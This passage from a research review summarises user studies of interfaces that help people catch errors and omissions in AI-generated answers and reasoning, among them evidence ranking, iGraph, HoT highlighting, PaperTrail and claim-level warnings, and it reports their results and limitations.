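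The order of the evidence can matter too. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compares ranked evidence, which readers see one sentence at a time, with a selected set of sentences. People successfully verified 94% of claims with the ranking and 74% with the selection. They also read fewer sentences with the ranking, an average of 2.5 compared with 3.9.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested several interactive formats for reasoning traces. With the best one, iGraph, people found the exact step containing an error 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. They also took less time (57.9 seconds compared with 64.7), but that difference was not statistically significant.

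### Marking what is missing or unsupported

A display that points to evidence can fail to help readers notice an omission. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the facts from the question that it uses in its reasoning. Some readers accepted wrong answers when the highlighting or the reasoning was incomplete. In one case, the model had not highlighted a 37-yard field goal at the end of a passage about a football game. In another, it highlighted the right numbers but left out a subtraction. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Park and colleagues also found that people were worse at noticing missing steps than contradictions or invented details.

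PaperTrail is designed to make omissions visible. It splits the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that have no support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars missions, and could question a chatbot about the papers. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, in which clicking a citation opened the exact source text.

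People trusted the language model significantly less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 out of 7, p = 0.015), but they relied on it about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance as the similarity between the AI's draft and the edited version, where 1 means that the person changed nothing. This similarity was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it (p = 0.313). People also found PaperTrail less usable.

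The experiment didn't count the errors people caught, so this result doesn't show that PaperTrail failed to help them catch errors. Someone might check a sentence and rightly leave it alone, or improve its style and miss a false claim. With only 26 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect on editing. It didn't test whether quotations are better than plain links, because the ordinary interface already showed exact quotations.

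The conditions also discouraged careful checking. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and over half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that it had made them rely on the AI more. The system was also slow, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had kept them from using it properly.

PaperTrail's marks can be wrong too. On two test sets, its software found 62% and 88% of the claims in the reference lists. Any claim it misses in an answer gets no warning, and a reader might take that to mean the claim is supported.

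Zhu and colleagues had more success with warnings based on an outside check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in explanations from three smaller models, and another model rewrote the explanations to flag the doubtful claims. Error verifiability rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both sets of factual questions. For mathematics, a model compared each answer with alternatives and noted where they differed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.

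Making low-confidence answers sound less certain helped much less, with typical gains under 0.02, because the models' confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. A warning seems to need information about the specific claim to be useful, and the generic objections in some two-sided explanations lack that too.

The raters for these warnings were language models, so the benefit for people is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues did test explanations without warnings on 19 students. The students correctly judged 83.6% of answers to competition mathematics problems when they saw no explanation and 80.9% when they saw one.
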